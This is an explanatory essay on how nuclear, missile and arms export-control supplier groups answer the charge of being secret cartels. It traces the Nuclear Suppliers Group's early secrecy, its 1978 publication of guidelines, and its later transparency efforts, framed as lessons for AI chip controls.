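# How nuclear, missile and arms export-control groups answer the charge of being secret cartels, and what this means for AI chip suppliers

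## What supplier groups do and why excluded states call them cartels

Export controls are national laws that require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since the 1970s, the governments whose companies make the most sensitive of these goods have coordinated their controls in small informal bodies, which diplomats call supplier groups or export-control regimes. Members agree on common export rules without a treaty, and each applies them through its own law. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists four such groups: the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

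Most states have no seat in any of these groups, yet their companies and laboratories need licences to buy what the members sell. An excluded state here means any state subject to a group's controls without a seat in it, whether the members refused it, it was ineligible, or it never applied. Since the nuclear group's early days as the "London Club", excluded states have complained that the groups are cartels that meet in secret, shut others out, apply their rules selectively and protect their members' trade. Governments that have agreed controls on AI chips since 2023 did so outside the four groups and are open to the same complaint.

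### From the common list to a refused sale

A group's work starts with a control list of items whose export needs a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two. Its Trigger List covers items made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment, and is so named because exporting them "triggers" safeguards, the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its Dual-Use List covers items with other industrial uses that could also contribute significantly to a weapons programme. Before adding a dual-use item, the members ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether control would be useful. The entries are narrow. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Reitmann's brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, gives the example of radiation shielding windows, for which extra technical criteria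 limit control to the advanced kind.

The group's guidelines are its common export rules for the items on these lists. They are politically but not legally binding. For Trigger List items, the guidelines require the buyer's government to give a formal assurance that the goods will not be used in a nuclear explosive, and to protect them physically. A government without nuclear weapons must also have full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its nuclear material, not just what it imported. For dual-use items, the guidelines set criteria for judging risk, and licensing officers have more discretion.

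Suppose a firm in Country A, a member of the nuclear group, wants to sell twenty high-grade vacuum pumps to a chemical works in Country C, an excluded state. The pumps match an entry on the Dual-Use List, which Country A has copied into its own law, so the firm applies to its government for a licence. The group itself never sees applications. The officers ask whether such pumps suit a chemical works, whether the buyer has ever taken part in clandestine procurement, and whether Country C's export controls are good enough to stop the pumps from being re-exported. They also look for earlier refusals by other members. They conclude that the works has no process that needs pumps of this quality, and refuse the licence.

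Country A then notifies the other members through a secure online system, which the United States runs. The chemical works still needs pumps, so it approaches a manufacturer in Country B, also a member. Country B's officers find the notice and must consult Country A before they approve the sale. *Missile Technology FAQs*, from the US licensing office BIS, calls this the "no undercut" policy and says it covers the same or similar items for the same end-user. Without it, a determined buyer could keep trying other members until one approved the sale.

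Country B can still issue the licence after consulting Country A. The duty is weaker in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under its founding document, as reproduced in EDAM (2012), one member's refusal does not oblige others to refuse, and a member that goes ahead only has to notify the rest, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60.

Country A could have stopped the pumps even if they had fallen just short of the technical threshold, because members' laws contain a "catch-all" clause that requires a licence for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear explosive programme. BIS notes that the missile group's no-undercut policy does not cover catch-all refusals, although many governments take such refusals into account anyway.

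Country C can read the list and the criteria but not the refusal notice. The members have not agreed to share such notices even with the IAEA because, as Reitmann reports, some members worry about the commercially sensitive information in them. If Country C thinks the threshold for pumps is too low, it can tell the group's chair, but any change needs the agreement of all 48 members. This consensus rule lets any one member block a decision, including the admission of a new member.

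The system also has weaknesses among its own members. Nobody verifies that a member applies the guidelines correctly, and Reitmann finds that members have shared less information as relations among them have worsened. In the invented case, Country A might not report its refusal because it no longer trusts every member, and Country B would then sell the pumps in good faith.

### The two treaty articles

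The nuclear export rules grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, and much of the dispute over them is about how to interpret it. Under Article III.2, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each party undertakes not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen exporting states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what it meant and to apply it "on a basis of fair commercial competition". This group, the Zangger Committee, now has 39 members, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group used its export-control list as a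 starting point.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in keeping with the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. It also commits them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those purposes.

Exporting states read Article IV through Article III. They argue that nuclear cooperation depends on trust, that controls create this trust, and that each state must decide for itself what it can responsibly sell. In its statement to the treaty's 2026 review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented its work as a contribution to the exercise of the inalienable right. Importing states tend to read Article IV as a promise made in return for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspectors, so they see any further refusal to supply them as taking back part of what they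 are due. The conferences that review the treaty every five years have left room for both readings. The 2000 conference asked in its final document that supplier arrangements be transparent and not hamper parties' development of nuclear energy. The 2010 conference encouraged parties to draw on multilaterally agreed guidelines when they write their own controls.

Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty already accept full-scope safeguards, so the condition requiring them affects states that never joined, above all India (until the group exempted it in 2008) and Pakistan. The two readings therefore do not conflict over this condition, at least among treaty parties. Two later additions also affect treaty parties. In 1992 the group extended its controls to dual-use items, which Article III.2 does not mention. In 1994 it adopted the principle that a supplier should authorise a transfer only when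 satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to proliferation, whatever the buyer's treaty status.

Exporters have a good reason for both additions. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* recounts that Iraq was a party to the treaty when it built a clandestine weapons programme, largely with dual-use imports that no list then covered. But an honest importer's access now depends on how far officials in another country trust it, and it has no forum in which to contest their view.

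Missiles and conventional arms have no equivalent of Article IV, so an excluded state that objects to the MTCR or Wassenaar cannot invoke a treaty right to technology and has to argue from fairness or development.

### Three groups side by side

The table draws on the nuclear group's and the MTCR's descriptions of themselves, and on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

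| Group | Founded | Members | Items covered | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material, reactors and fuel-cycle plant; nuclear-related dual-use items | Guidelines and both control lists, as IAEA information circulars (INFCIRCs); a statement after each annual meeting |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg over 300 km; other missiles with that range; components, software and technology | Guidelines, control list and basic documents, on its website |
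| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms; dual-use goods and technologies | Founding document, control lists, best-practice papers, annual statement by the chair |

The nuclear group calls its members "participating governments", and the missile group calls them "partners". The nuclear, missile and arms groups all decide by consensus and keep their meetings and members' refusal notices confidential, but their rules differ in strictness. The missile group divides its list of controlled items into two categories. Category I covers complete long-range systems and their major subsystems, and members presume they will refuse to export these, whatever the purpose. The only exports they ban outright are factories for making Category I items.

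### Four complaints in one word

An economic cartel is an agreement among competing sellers to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, so that all of them earn more than they would by competing. The charge that supplier groups are cartels combines four complaints, and the comparison with an economic cartel fits some of them better than others.

Secrecy is the oldest complaint. Supplier groups now publish their agreements but keep their deliberations secret, whereas a price-fixing cartel usually hides the agreement itself because it is illegal in most countries. In INFCIRC/539, the nuclear group's public account of itself, members acknowledge the complaint and defend confidentiality because it allows frank discussion, which makes consensus easier. The same is true of most diplomacy, but it does not help a state that wants to know why a sale fell through. Reitmann contrasts the group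 with the IAEA, which livestreams the plenary sessions of its General Conference.

The nuclear group resembles a cartel less closely in whom it excludes. A cartel keeps out the customers it means to overcharge, but most members of the nuclear group are themselves major importers of nuclear goods and must give one another the same assurances as anyone else. The members also encourage every other state to become an adherent, which means declaring that it will follow the guidelines without being a member. By the group's own account, adherence brings "no rights or privileges". Adherents accept the restraint without a vote on what it should be, an arrangement that a cartel would also want for its rivals.

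Selectivity means that the same rule produces different results for different buyers. Cartels do this on purpose when they divide up markets. The Wassenaar Arrangement declares that it is "not directed against any state or group of states", and the other groups' rules are also general, but members have applied them less evenly. Russia supplied India, and China supplied Pakistan, under exceptions in the nuclear guidelines for reactor safety or for older contracts. Other members objected that the exceptions did not fit, but without collective licensing or enforcement they could not stop the exports.

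The complaint about commercial advantage is the hardest to settle, because the groups openly manage competition among their members. NTI records that members of the missile group tell one another which exports they have refused "to ensure no commercial advantage". In slides for diplomats at the 2026 review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) described a "conscious effort to balance trade and security interests". This does sound like a cartel's agreement not to undercut, but cartel members profit by agreeing not to charge less, whereas members of a supplier group lose sales by agreeing not to supply buyers that another member has judged dangerous.

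Supplier states can still benefit from refusing exports even when they have no bad motive. The nuclear guidelines call for particular caution with enrichment and reprocessing technology. A country that cannot buy the technology to make its own reactor fuel keeps buying fuel, quite possibly from companies in the states that refused to sell it the technology.

The groups usually reply that they restrict supply for security reasons and refuse few exports. The nuclear group has no mechanism for limiting supply and does not decide on licences collectively. Its members say that they have refused few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The MTCR likewise says that "Export licenses are not bans". In its founding document, which the WTO quotes, Wassenaar promises that it "will not impede bona fide civil transactions".

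The first half of this reply is strong, because without quotas, agreed prices or allotted customers, a supplier group lacks the means by which a cartel makes money. The second half depends on trusting the members, since only they see the refusal notices. A count of refusals also leaves out orders that buyers never placed because they expected to be refused. In published European Union figures, refusals are a tiny fraction of exports, but those figures cover all of the Union's trade and reveal little about the few countries and products where controls matter most.

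### Publication, outreach and admission

Besides replying to the charge, the groups have changed some of what they do in response. They publish their guidelines and lists, and they have admitted some states that used to be outside. They also offer non-members briefings, visits, seminars and dialogues, which they call outreach.

Publishing the rules lets an excluded state's government and companies see in advance what needs a licence, and the government can copy the rules into national law if it wishes. The published rules don't show how members voted or whom they refused. Outreach gives the state someone to question, and the nuclear group describes its sessions as a chance for outsiders to brief the members too, but no rule obliges the members to act on what they hear.

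Membership is the most valuable thing a supplier group offers and the hardest to get. The nuclear group's members consider whether a candidate can supply listed items, follows the guidelines, enforces its own export controls and honours the NPT or an equivalent treaty. MTCR's *Membership* page describes a similar test, which includes visits to the candidate's capital by officials from four member governments. The MTCR gives candidates no observer status while they wait. Even a candidate that meets every criterion needs the consent of every member. Joining may change a state's purchases little, because MTCR members have agreed that membership does not entitle a state to another member's technology or oblige any member to supply it.

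## The London Club's secrecy and its decision to publish, 1974–1978

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed, and no safeguards applied to the reactor. The United States had supplied heavy water for it. A month after the test Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

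The Zangger Committee could not close the gap because its list covered material and equipment but not technology, meaning designs and know-how, and because France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and so stayed out of the committee. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a study based on British files, quotes Charles Van Doren, a senior American arms control official, conceding that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the treaty. The United States wanted a new body outside the treaty that France could join.

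### Kissinger's choice of a small meeting

In August 1974 Fred Iklé, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Winston Lord, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, gave Kissinger two options for bringing the suppliers together. Their memorandum, *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Proliferation*, described a restricted meeting of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The alternative was a larger, more public conference that would add countries such as Sweden, the Netherlands, Australia, South Africa and India.

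Iklé and Lord anticipated the cartel charge eight months before the group first met. They wrote that a larger conference would "diminish the appearance of a suppliers' cartel", and that Japan might not want to attend a "small cartel-like meeting". They expected both the uninvited industrial states and the "nuclear have-nots" to react badly to a small meeting. They proposed keeping it quiet, since a low profile could reduce polarisation.

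The case for the small meeting was mostly practical. Seven major exporters could agree more easily than sixteen or twenty governments, many of which mainly imported nuclear goods. Once the list grew, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil would almost certainly want to attend. Publicity was also a problem, because some governments were more willing to restrain their exports than to promise restraint in public.

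India, whose test had prompted the effort, was another reason to keep the meeting small. Iklé and Lord thought that a large conference would have to include India, which would then probably "play a spoiling role", and that the suppliers could more easily agree on how to deal with India if it was absent. Most of the State Department's bureaus favoured the small meeting, though the East Asian and African bureaus wanted a larger one. On 7 September 1974 Kissinger chose the "low-visibility meeting among the most advanced nuclear industrial states". Iklé and Lord had suggested softening the effect by presenting the seven as a nucleus that might later grow.

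### The promise that brought France in

The plan depended on France, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French officials worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the suppliers as a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and that the other suppliers would isolate France and press it to accept policies it disliked. They told the Americans that they did not want to be accused of helping to "gang up" on states outside the NPT, or even on some inside it.

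President Giscard d'Estaing had another objection when he met President Ford and Kissinger in Martinique in December 1974. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he complained that an electronics sale to Poland had taken three years to get through CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies jointly vetted strategic exports to the communist bloc. Kissinger replied that the nuclear suppliers would agree only on safeguards, and each could then sell "all the reactors they can" without asking any central authority. He said Washington wanted to end "competition in safeguards".

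Importing governments had been able to play one supplier off against another to get lighter inspections. Common rules would take away that bargaining power even if they did not limit sales.

Giscard also said it would be important to include India. Kissinger answered that India would accept multilateral safeguards, but not safeguards that applied to India alone. The members returned to the idea in November 1975 and discussed inviting developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan. Stewart found that they made no decision.

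In the spring of 1975 the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, set conditions for France to attend a meeting of nuclear suppliers. Kissinger met the French ambassador on 18 April and accepted them. Under the terms recorded in the State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975), members would decide by consensus, decisions would not be retroactive, and meetings would be "informal and confidential". The seven governments met in London a week later.

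Because decisions were not retroactive, the two sales that most worried Washington, France's to Pakistan and West Germany's to Brazil, were left to bilateral talks. The group decided by consensus, so France could block full-scope safeguards, which Canada wanted as a condition of every sale. French officials considered this condition "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and Washington stayed out of the debate to avoid isolating France. The guidelines that members agreed on in November 1975 therefore required safeguards only on what a supplier exported and what the buyer derived from it.

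France feared that the London Club would look like a cartel, and secrecy protected the French government from that accusation as long as critics did not know the group was meeting. Once news of the meetings leaked, the secrecy gave critics another reason to suspect the group.

### Keeping the secret

The members met again in London on 18 and 19 June 1975 to work on common rules for nuclear trade. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's record, *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (1975), shows that they ended by discussing how to handle leaks and what to say about the meeting.

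Less than two weeks later the MP Andrew Faulds asked the British government for a statement on the recent London meeting about "the control of supplies of nuclear materials". Roy Hattersley, a Foreign Office minister, gave a written reply, printed in Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament. He said that some governments had met to discuss "common problems concerning nuclear energy", that this was "not unusual", and that he could give no account of an informal and confidential discussion. He was right that such meetings were not unusual, because Western suppliers had met in the 1960s, at first also in secret. But he named no country and did not mention exports, which Faulds had asked about. In December, after the members had agreed their guidelines, Robin Cook asked about the group by name. In Hansard's *Nuclear Suppliers Group Meeting*, Hattersley repeated his phrase about common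 problems and added that the talks were "multilateral and confidential".

By then the press knew more about the talks than Parliament did. In October 1975 the *Financial Times* had published an article on their progress. Stewart reports that a British official deplored the article to his American counterparts because it might lose them French cooperation. In 1976 the Soviet news agency TASS reported on a meeting of the "London Club" and named eleven participating countries. The British Embassy in Moscow's summary of this public report, *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (1976), is marked as a restricted document.

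At the June 1976 meeting some members, Sweden in particular, argued for making the group's existence public so that recipient governments would not grow suspicious. Others replied that confidentiality kept the group flexible and effective, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Pages 20-23 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (1976). The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (1976) records that from November members could disclose the group's existence and membership, but would keep their work secret until they had finished revising the guidelines.

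British ministers hardly used this new freedom. On 17 November 1976, days after that meeting, the MP Nigel Forman asked about progress in the "London Club". The minister, John Tomlinson, confirmed that officials from "a number of countries" had met, but named none. Forman called the answer "laconic" and argued that the government needed the support of Parliament and the public on such a serious matter. Another MP, Frank Hooley, said that secrecy would only add to public disquiet. According to Hansard, Tomlinson told both that the participants had agreed that they could make progress only in confidence.

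Importing states were in a worse position than British MPs. From late 1975 the members had guidelines that set conditions on what these states could buy, but they did not officially release the text until 1978. Stewart notes that officials had recognised as early as 1975 that they would have to publish the rules in some form so that companies in member states could comply.

### Telegram 229507

By September 1977 the group had fifteen members. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia had joined in 1976, and Switzerland in 1977. The members had left out Australia because inviting it as a uranium producer would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too.

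The group was also close to breaking up. President Carter's administration, in office since January, had reversed Kissinger's policy and was pressing for full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany refused and wanted to wind up the group's work. The Soviet Union, which also wanted the safeguards, threatened to walk out over their refusal. The members met in London on 20 and 21 September under a British chairman, Patrick Moberly, and agreed to publish their guidelines through the IAEA.

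Two days later the State Department sent its embassies an assessment that Van Doren had drafted, telegram 229507, *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977). He wrote that the American delegation had gone to London mainly to keep the group alive and to leave open the chance of adopting full-scope safeguards later. The delegation would have preferred to postpone publication until the members had adopted them.

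Van Doren did not explain this preference, but the telegram suggests a reason. Congress was preparing a law directing the administration to strengthen common supplier controls, and publication would show that the common standard was weaker than Washington wanted. Stewart found another reason in the British files. Joseph Nye, the Carter official responsible for non-proliferation, had pointed out to Moberly that publishing the guidelines and enlarging the group could help France argue that the group had finished its work and did not need to meet again.

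Washington gave way on publication for several reasons. Van Doren saw "some merit in defusing the criticism" that the suppliers were a "secret cartel", since outsiders might have imagined their decisions to be "more restrictive than they actually are". Publication would also answer members of Congress who had criticised the administration for keeping the guidelines secret, and satisfy the Dutch and the Swedes, who had long been uneasy about the secrecy. Two of these three pressures came from inside the supplier countries. Van Doren treated the third, the cartel charge, as a misunderstanding that the published text would correct. On that view there was no need to ask the importing states about their objections, and he reported no plan to consult them.

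Van Doren also took comfort in the procedure. Moberly would circulate a model covering letter, each government would send him its own draft, and he would consult the others about any discrepancies. No government would publish until Moberly found all the letters generally acceptable and every member was ready. Van Doren thought this protected Washington against "untimely publication" and unacceptable wording. It would also help to prevent the impression that the suppliers' consensus was breaking down, as it nearly had a month earlier.

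The procedure also let Washington delay the release until after an October conference on the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE). Carter had launched this study of how countries could use nuclear power with less risk of spreading weapons. Van Doren did not want comments on the guidelines to disrupt the conference. So although he hoped publication would eventually calm the critics, he expected their first reaction to cause trouble.

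The prospect of publication had already affected the members' discussions. The guidelines applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons. In London, West Germany tried to change this, with some support from Japan and Canada, pointing out that many of the provisions, such as those on physical security, made sense for every buyer. The Germans feared how their public and parliament would react to a published text that seemed to widen the NPT's distinction between states with and without nuclear weapons. Excluded states were making a similar objection. The attempt failed, although Van Doren thought the three governments might raise the point in their covering letters.

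As the members prepared to publish their guidelines, the American delegation made clear that the group would admit new members only with unanimous approval. Van Doren explained that this would stop others from "adding members who would oppose improvements in the guidelines". The requirement also let the United States keep out any country that might weaken them.

### What the first circular disclosed

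On 11 January 1978 the fifteen governments sent their letters to the IAEA, which circulated them the following month as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). Each letter included the same sixteen paragraphs of guidelines, trigger list and standards for protecting nuclear material against theft. The governments wrote that they hoped others would base their export policies on these documents.

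An importing government could now see the conditions of a purchase in some detail. It would have to rule out nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on the goods, and obtain the same assurances from anyone to whom it passed them on. A buyer of an enrichment plant would also need the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

One far-reaching rule applied when a country imported a gas centrifuge plant and later built a second one itself. If the second started up within a period of at least twenty years after the first, the suppliers would conclusively presume that it used the imported technology, and the country would have to put it under safeguards too. The country could not rebut this presumption, even if it had designed the second plant independently.

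Other parts of the guidelines were vaguer. Suppliers should "exercise restraint" in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the guidelines did not define restraint, so a government could not tell in advance whether anyone would sell it a plant of either kind. If suppliers suspected a buyer of breaking its commitments, they were to consult one another, establish the facts and agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear supplies. The guidelines did not entitle the accused government to a hearing, although suppliers could talk to it.

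The circular also confirmed Van Doren's point that the rules were looser than critics might have thought. The rules had no full-scope condition, so a supplier could have sold India a reactor as long as inspectors covered that reactor and the material from it, even if India kept the rest of its programme closed to them.

The governments disclosed very little about the group itself. Most wrote only that the documents had been "the subject of discussion" with "a number of other Governments". Only Czechoslovakia and Poland mentioned the "Nuclear Suppliers Group", in supplementary letters. None of the letters described the London meetings, explained how a state could join, or listed exports that the members had refused or argued about.

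The vetting had not removed every sign of disagreement. Czechoslovakia and Poland announced they would supply only non-nuclear-weapon states that accepted full-scope safeguards, and the Soviet Union and East Germany said they would keep pressing for all members to adopt this rule. A careful reader could infer that some other members had refused, but not which ones. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted they did not yet have the laws to apply the technology rules in full. Italy reserved its rights to peaceful nuclear use under Article IV of the NPT. The published documents left out the German objection to singling out states without nuclear weapons, and the first paragraph of the guidelines kept the distinction.

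### Thirteen years without a meeting

In September 1977 France agreed that the suppliers would meet again in 1978 if necessary. A working group on overlapping controls met in May and June 1978, but the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

Stewart attributes the gap mainly to France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards, which left the members unable to settle their main dispute. The Carter administration let the matter rest because it cared most about reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel, and hoped that INFCE would persuade other countries to do without it. Nye later told Stewart that INFCE had postponed the question of safeguards. Members also thought it unwise to meet before the 1980 NPT review conference, because export controls had become a sensitive subject.

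The cartel charge was also an argument against another meeting. In May 1978, three months after publication, French officials told the British that meeting again would revive "all of the old feelings among the non-members" that the suppliers were ganging up. They added that developing countries had always distrusted the group and would suspect it of planning to change the published guidelines. West Germany took a similar line. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Pages 15-17 from FCO 661098* (1978) adds that the French feared making the group more institutional, and that the Americans were not inclined to press for a meeting. France may have found the feelings of developing countries a convenient argument, since a meeting would also have exposed it to more criticism over safeguards.

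Not meeting hindered the members' security aims. From 1976 Britain had information that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which convert electrical current. Most inverters are ordinary industrial goods, but high-frequency models can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Because inverters were dual-use, they were not on the published trigger list. In the autumn of 1978 Britain decided to control them itself and approached other manufacturing countries one by one. By that year Pakistan already had working centrifuges. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have given the suppliers a place to coordinate such controls, and the delay makes this plausible. But Britain feared that approaching Moscow about Pakistan would give the Soviets an opening to exploit, so it might not have wanted to raise the matter in a group that included the Soviet Union.

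### Criticism after publication

Criticism of the London Club seems to have continued after it published its guidelines in February 1978, which suggests that secrecy was not the main grievance. The French warnings that spring are some evidence of this, although they were predictions by a government that did not want to meet. Better evidence comes from 1981, when Britain took its proposal for international controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. Officials reasoned that the committee's larger membership and its basis in the NPT made it "less open to criticism by the G77" (the caucus of developing countries at the United Nations) as a discriminatory body.

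The guidelines had by then been public for three years. British officials expected the G77 to attack the division between nuclear haves and have-nots, which publication had not changed. Britain also had other motives, including the hope that the Zangger Committee would push Switzerland, Professor Zangger's own country, to deal with exports of enrichment equipment. The surviving evidence largely records what supplier governments thought developing countries would say, but those governments had good reason to judge the mood correctly, and they acted on their judgment.

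Publication removed one complaint, because neither Congress nor an importing state could still say that the rules themselves were secret. But the suppliers stopped meeting at the same time. A government that objected to the twenty-year presumption in INFCIRC/254 could write to the fifteen capitals separately, but for thirteen years the suppliers held no meeting at which they might have answered it together.

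The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme led the members to meet again at The Hague in March 1991. Before the meeting, the Soviet representative in Vienna argued that the group should not reconvene in its old form and should include major customer states such as India. When the British asked, Moscow said it regretted the absence of emerging suppliers but welcomed the meeting. The members called the meeting informal, partly to placate the Soviet side. By April 1992 France had dropped its opposition, and the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Its meeting that month was the first after which it issued a public statement.

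## The Nuclear Suppliers Group's publications and briefings since 1995

In May 1995 the parties to the NPT met in New York, extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a set of principles, two of which concerned the suppliers. In one they endorsed the group's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards, though India and Pakistan, as non-parties, had no part in this. In the other they asked that "transparency in nuclear related export controls should be promoted" through dialogue among all interested parties to the treaty.

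The suppliers responded at their annual plenary in Buenos Aires in April 1996 by setting up a Transparency Working Group. Martine Letts, an Australian diplomat in Vienna, was chairing it by 1997. The working group wrote a public paper about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, organised two international seminars and proposed a website, which opened in 2002. In 1997 the members also released the memorandum of understanding that governs their dual-use controls, which had been an internal document.

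### The public paper, 1997 and 2026

The IAEA published the paper in September 1997 as INFCIRC/539, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997). The members have revised it nine times, most recently in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). They wrote the latest revision with that year's NPT review conference in mind, and the IAEA circulated it on 7 May, ten days after the conference opened.

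Much of the added text is useful to outsiders. The members now explain what each of their bodies does: a Consultative Group deals with the guidelines between plenaries, a Technical Experts Group advises it on list entries, and licensing and enforcement officers have their own meeting. They also describe the main rule changes since 1997, including the India waiver and a review of both control lists that produced 54 amendments by 2013. Some changes of wording affect the answer to the cartel charge.

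| Subject | 1997 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on trade | Guidelines work "without hindering" international trade | Trade is "not hindered unjustly" |
| Outsiders' complaint | "the lack of transparency" | "a perceived lack of transparency" |
| Commercial coordination | Members deny limiting supply, coordinating marketing or licensing collectively | Members deny limiting supply or licensing collectively |
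| Refused licences | 0.66 per cent of nuclear export licences, 1993–1996 | "Few NPT parties", with no figures |
| Confidential meetings | No defence offered | Members argue that confidentiality allows frank discussion |
| Adherence | A state may adhere without joining | Procedure, effects and a list of adherents on the website |

The new wording on trade is probably more accurate, since any export control hinders some sales. But the members also decide which hindrances are unjust.

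The licence figures are the most important omission. In 1997 the group reported that its members had approved 99.34 per cent of nuclear export licences over four years, or all but about one in 150. The figures came from 31 of the 34 members and gave no breakdown by buyer or item, so a country that suspected discrimination could not use them to check. Still, they covered nuclear licences specifically, whereas Reitmann's *Reforming the ‘London Club’* (2023) could cite only the European Union's overall share of refused exports, 0.03 per cent in 2020. The group's figures no longer appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019). The members still argue that they refuse very few exports, but outsiders now have less evidence for this than they had in 1997.

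In both editions the members acknowledge that outsiders object to having had no part in writing guidelines that may deprive them of nuclear technology or impose requirements on them. The members reply that they understand the concern, but have always aimed to meet their non-proliferation obligations and so make peaceful cooperation easier. Their reply explains their motives but doesn't give outsiders any part in the decisions.

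In 1997 the group added two arguments that it later dropped. It said that its growing and diverse membership showed it was "not a closed shop", and that most members had accepted the 1978 guidelines without having helped to draft them. But those members gained a vote on every later change when they joined, while states that follow the guidelines from outside the group have no vote.

### The seminars of 1997, 1999 and 2009

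The first seminar took place in the IAEA's boardroom in Vienna on 7 and 8 October 1997. The members invited every state, whether or not it had joined the NPT, along with academics and people from industry. They chose Abdul Minty of South Africa as chairman. He had once directed a world campaign against nuclear collaboration with the apartheid government. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls in Nuclear Non-Proliferation* contains the programme and his opening remarks, in which he conceded that the suppliers' objectives had not always been "fully understood or properly explained".

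Three of the twelve speakers came from states outside the group. P. Rama Rao chaired India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, M. S. Ayatollahi was Iran's representative to the IAEA, and Freddy Sagala was a senior official of Indonesia's atomic energy agency. The keynote speakers were Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA since 1981, and officials from the United States, Britain and Finland, all members of the group. The three outsiders spoke as commentators, so critics took part only by responding, for fifteen minutes each, to a longer keynote speech.

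Blix acknowledged the continuing criticism that some restrictions amounted to a denial of technology. He also conceded that the NPT does not prohibit exports of enrichment or reprocessing plants, although concerns about proliferation would by then rule out practically all such sales. He thought that more governments had come to accept export controls, especially after learning how much Iraq had managed to import, but he did not believe that they were ready to seek a consensus on the subject within the IAEA.

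Few of the answers that outsiders received from the floor are on record. Minty announced that there would be no formal records or official report, and he asked participants not to attribute remarks. The published booklet contains only the speakers' papers and the chairman's remarks. These rules may have helped officials on both sides speak freely, which is also the members' argument for closing their own meetings. They also meant that an excluded state could not later hold a member to its replies.

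For its second seminar, on 8 and 9 April 1999, the group moved to the United Nations in New York, where nearly every state has a mission. It invited all UN members and gave developing countries special support to attend. Critics on the programme included Miguel Marín Bosch, a diplomat from Mexico, which had not yet joined the group, and Cyrus Nasseri of Iran, who spoke about the group's effect on "the Right to Access".

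Blix, now retired from the IAEA, chaired the seminar. In his opening remarks, printed in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *2nd NSG International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls*, he asked why the group should not move all its work into the IAEA, if its procedures were so open and people recognised the need for them. This would give far more states a say in the rules. One answer was the doubt he had expressed in Vienna about reaching a consensus within the IAEA. In expressing it, he had also conceded that the rules lacked the general agreement that the group's defenders sometimes claimed.

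Alec Baer, who gave the opening paper, was unusually critical for a speaker at the group's own event. He said that both France and the Soviet Union had asked for secrecy in 1975. France did not want to seem to be moving closer to the NPT, and the Soviet Union feared losing prestige in the Third World. Nobody took minutes at the first meeting. Baer called the emphasis on confidentiality "exaggerated" and thought it had damaged the group's image for years.

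He also explained two of the admissions of 1976 and 1977. The Netherlands ran the Urenco enrichment business with West Germany and Britain. After the *New York Times* wrote about the group on 18 June 1975, the Dutch realised that its decisions on sensitive technology would bind them although they had no say in them. The Swiss official Claude Zangger complained that the suppliers had not invited him to their discussions. Both countries were admitted.

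Developing countries have made much the same complaint as the Dutch, that others write rules affecting them, and the group's members have mostly answered with papers and seminars. The group had a practical reason to treat the Dutch differently, since it needed other enrichment and reactor suppliers to cooperate for its controls to work, but this still meant that a supplier state's objection clearly carried more weight.

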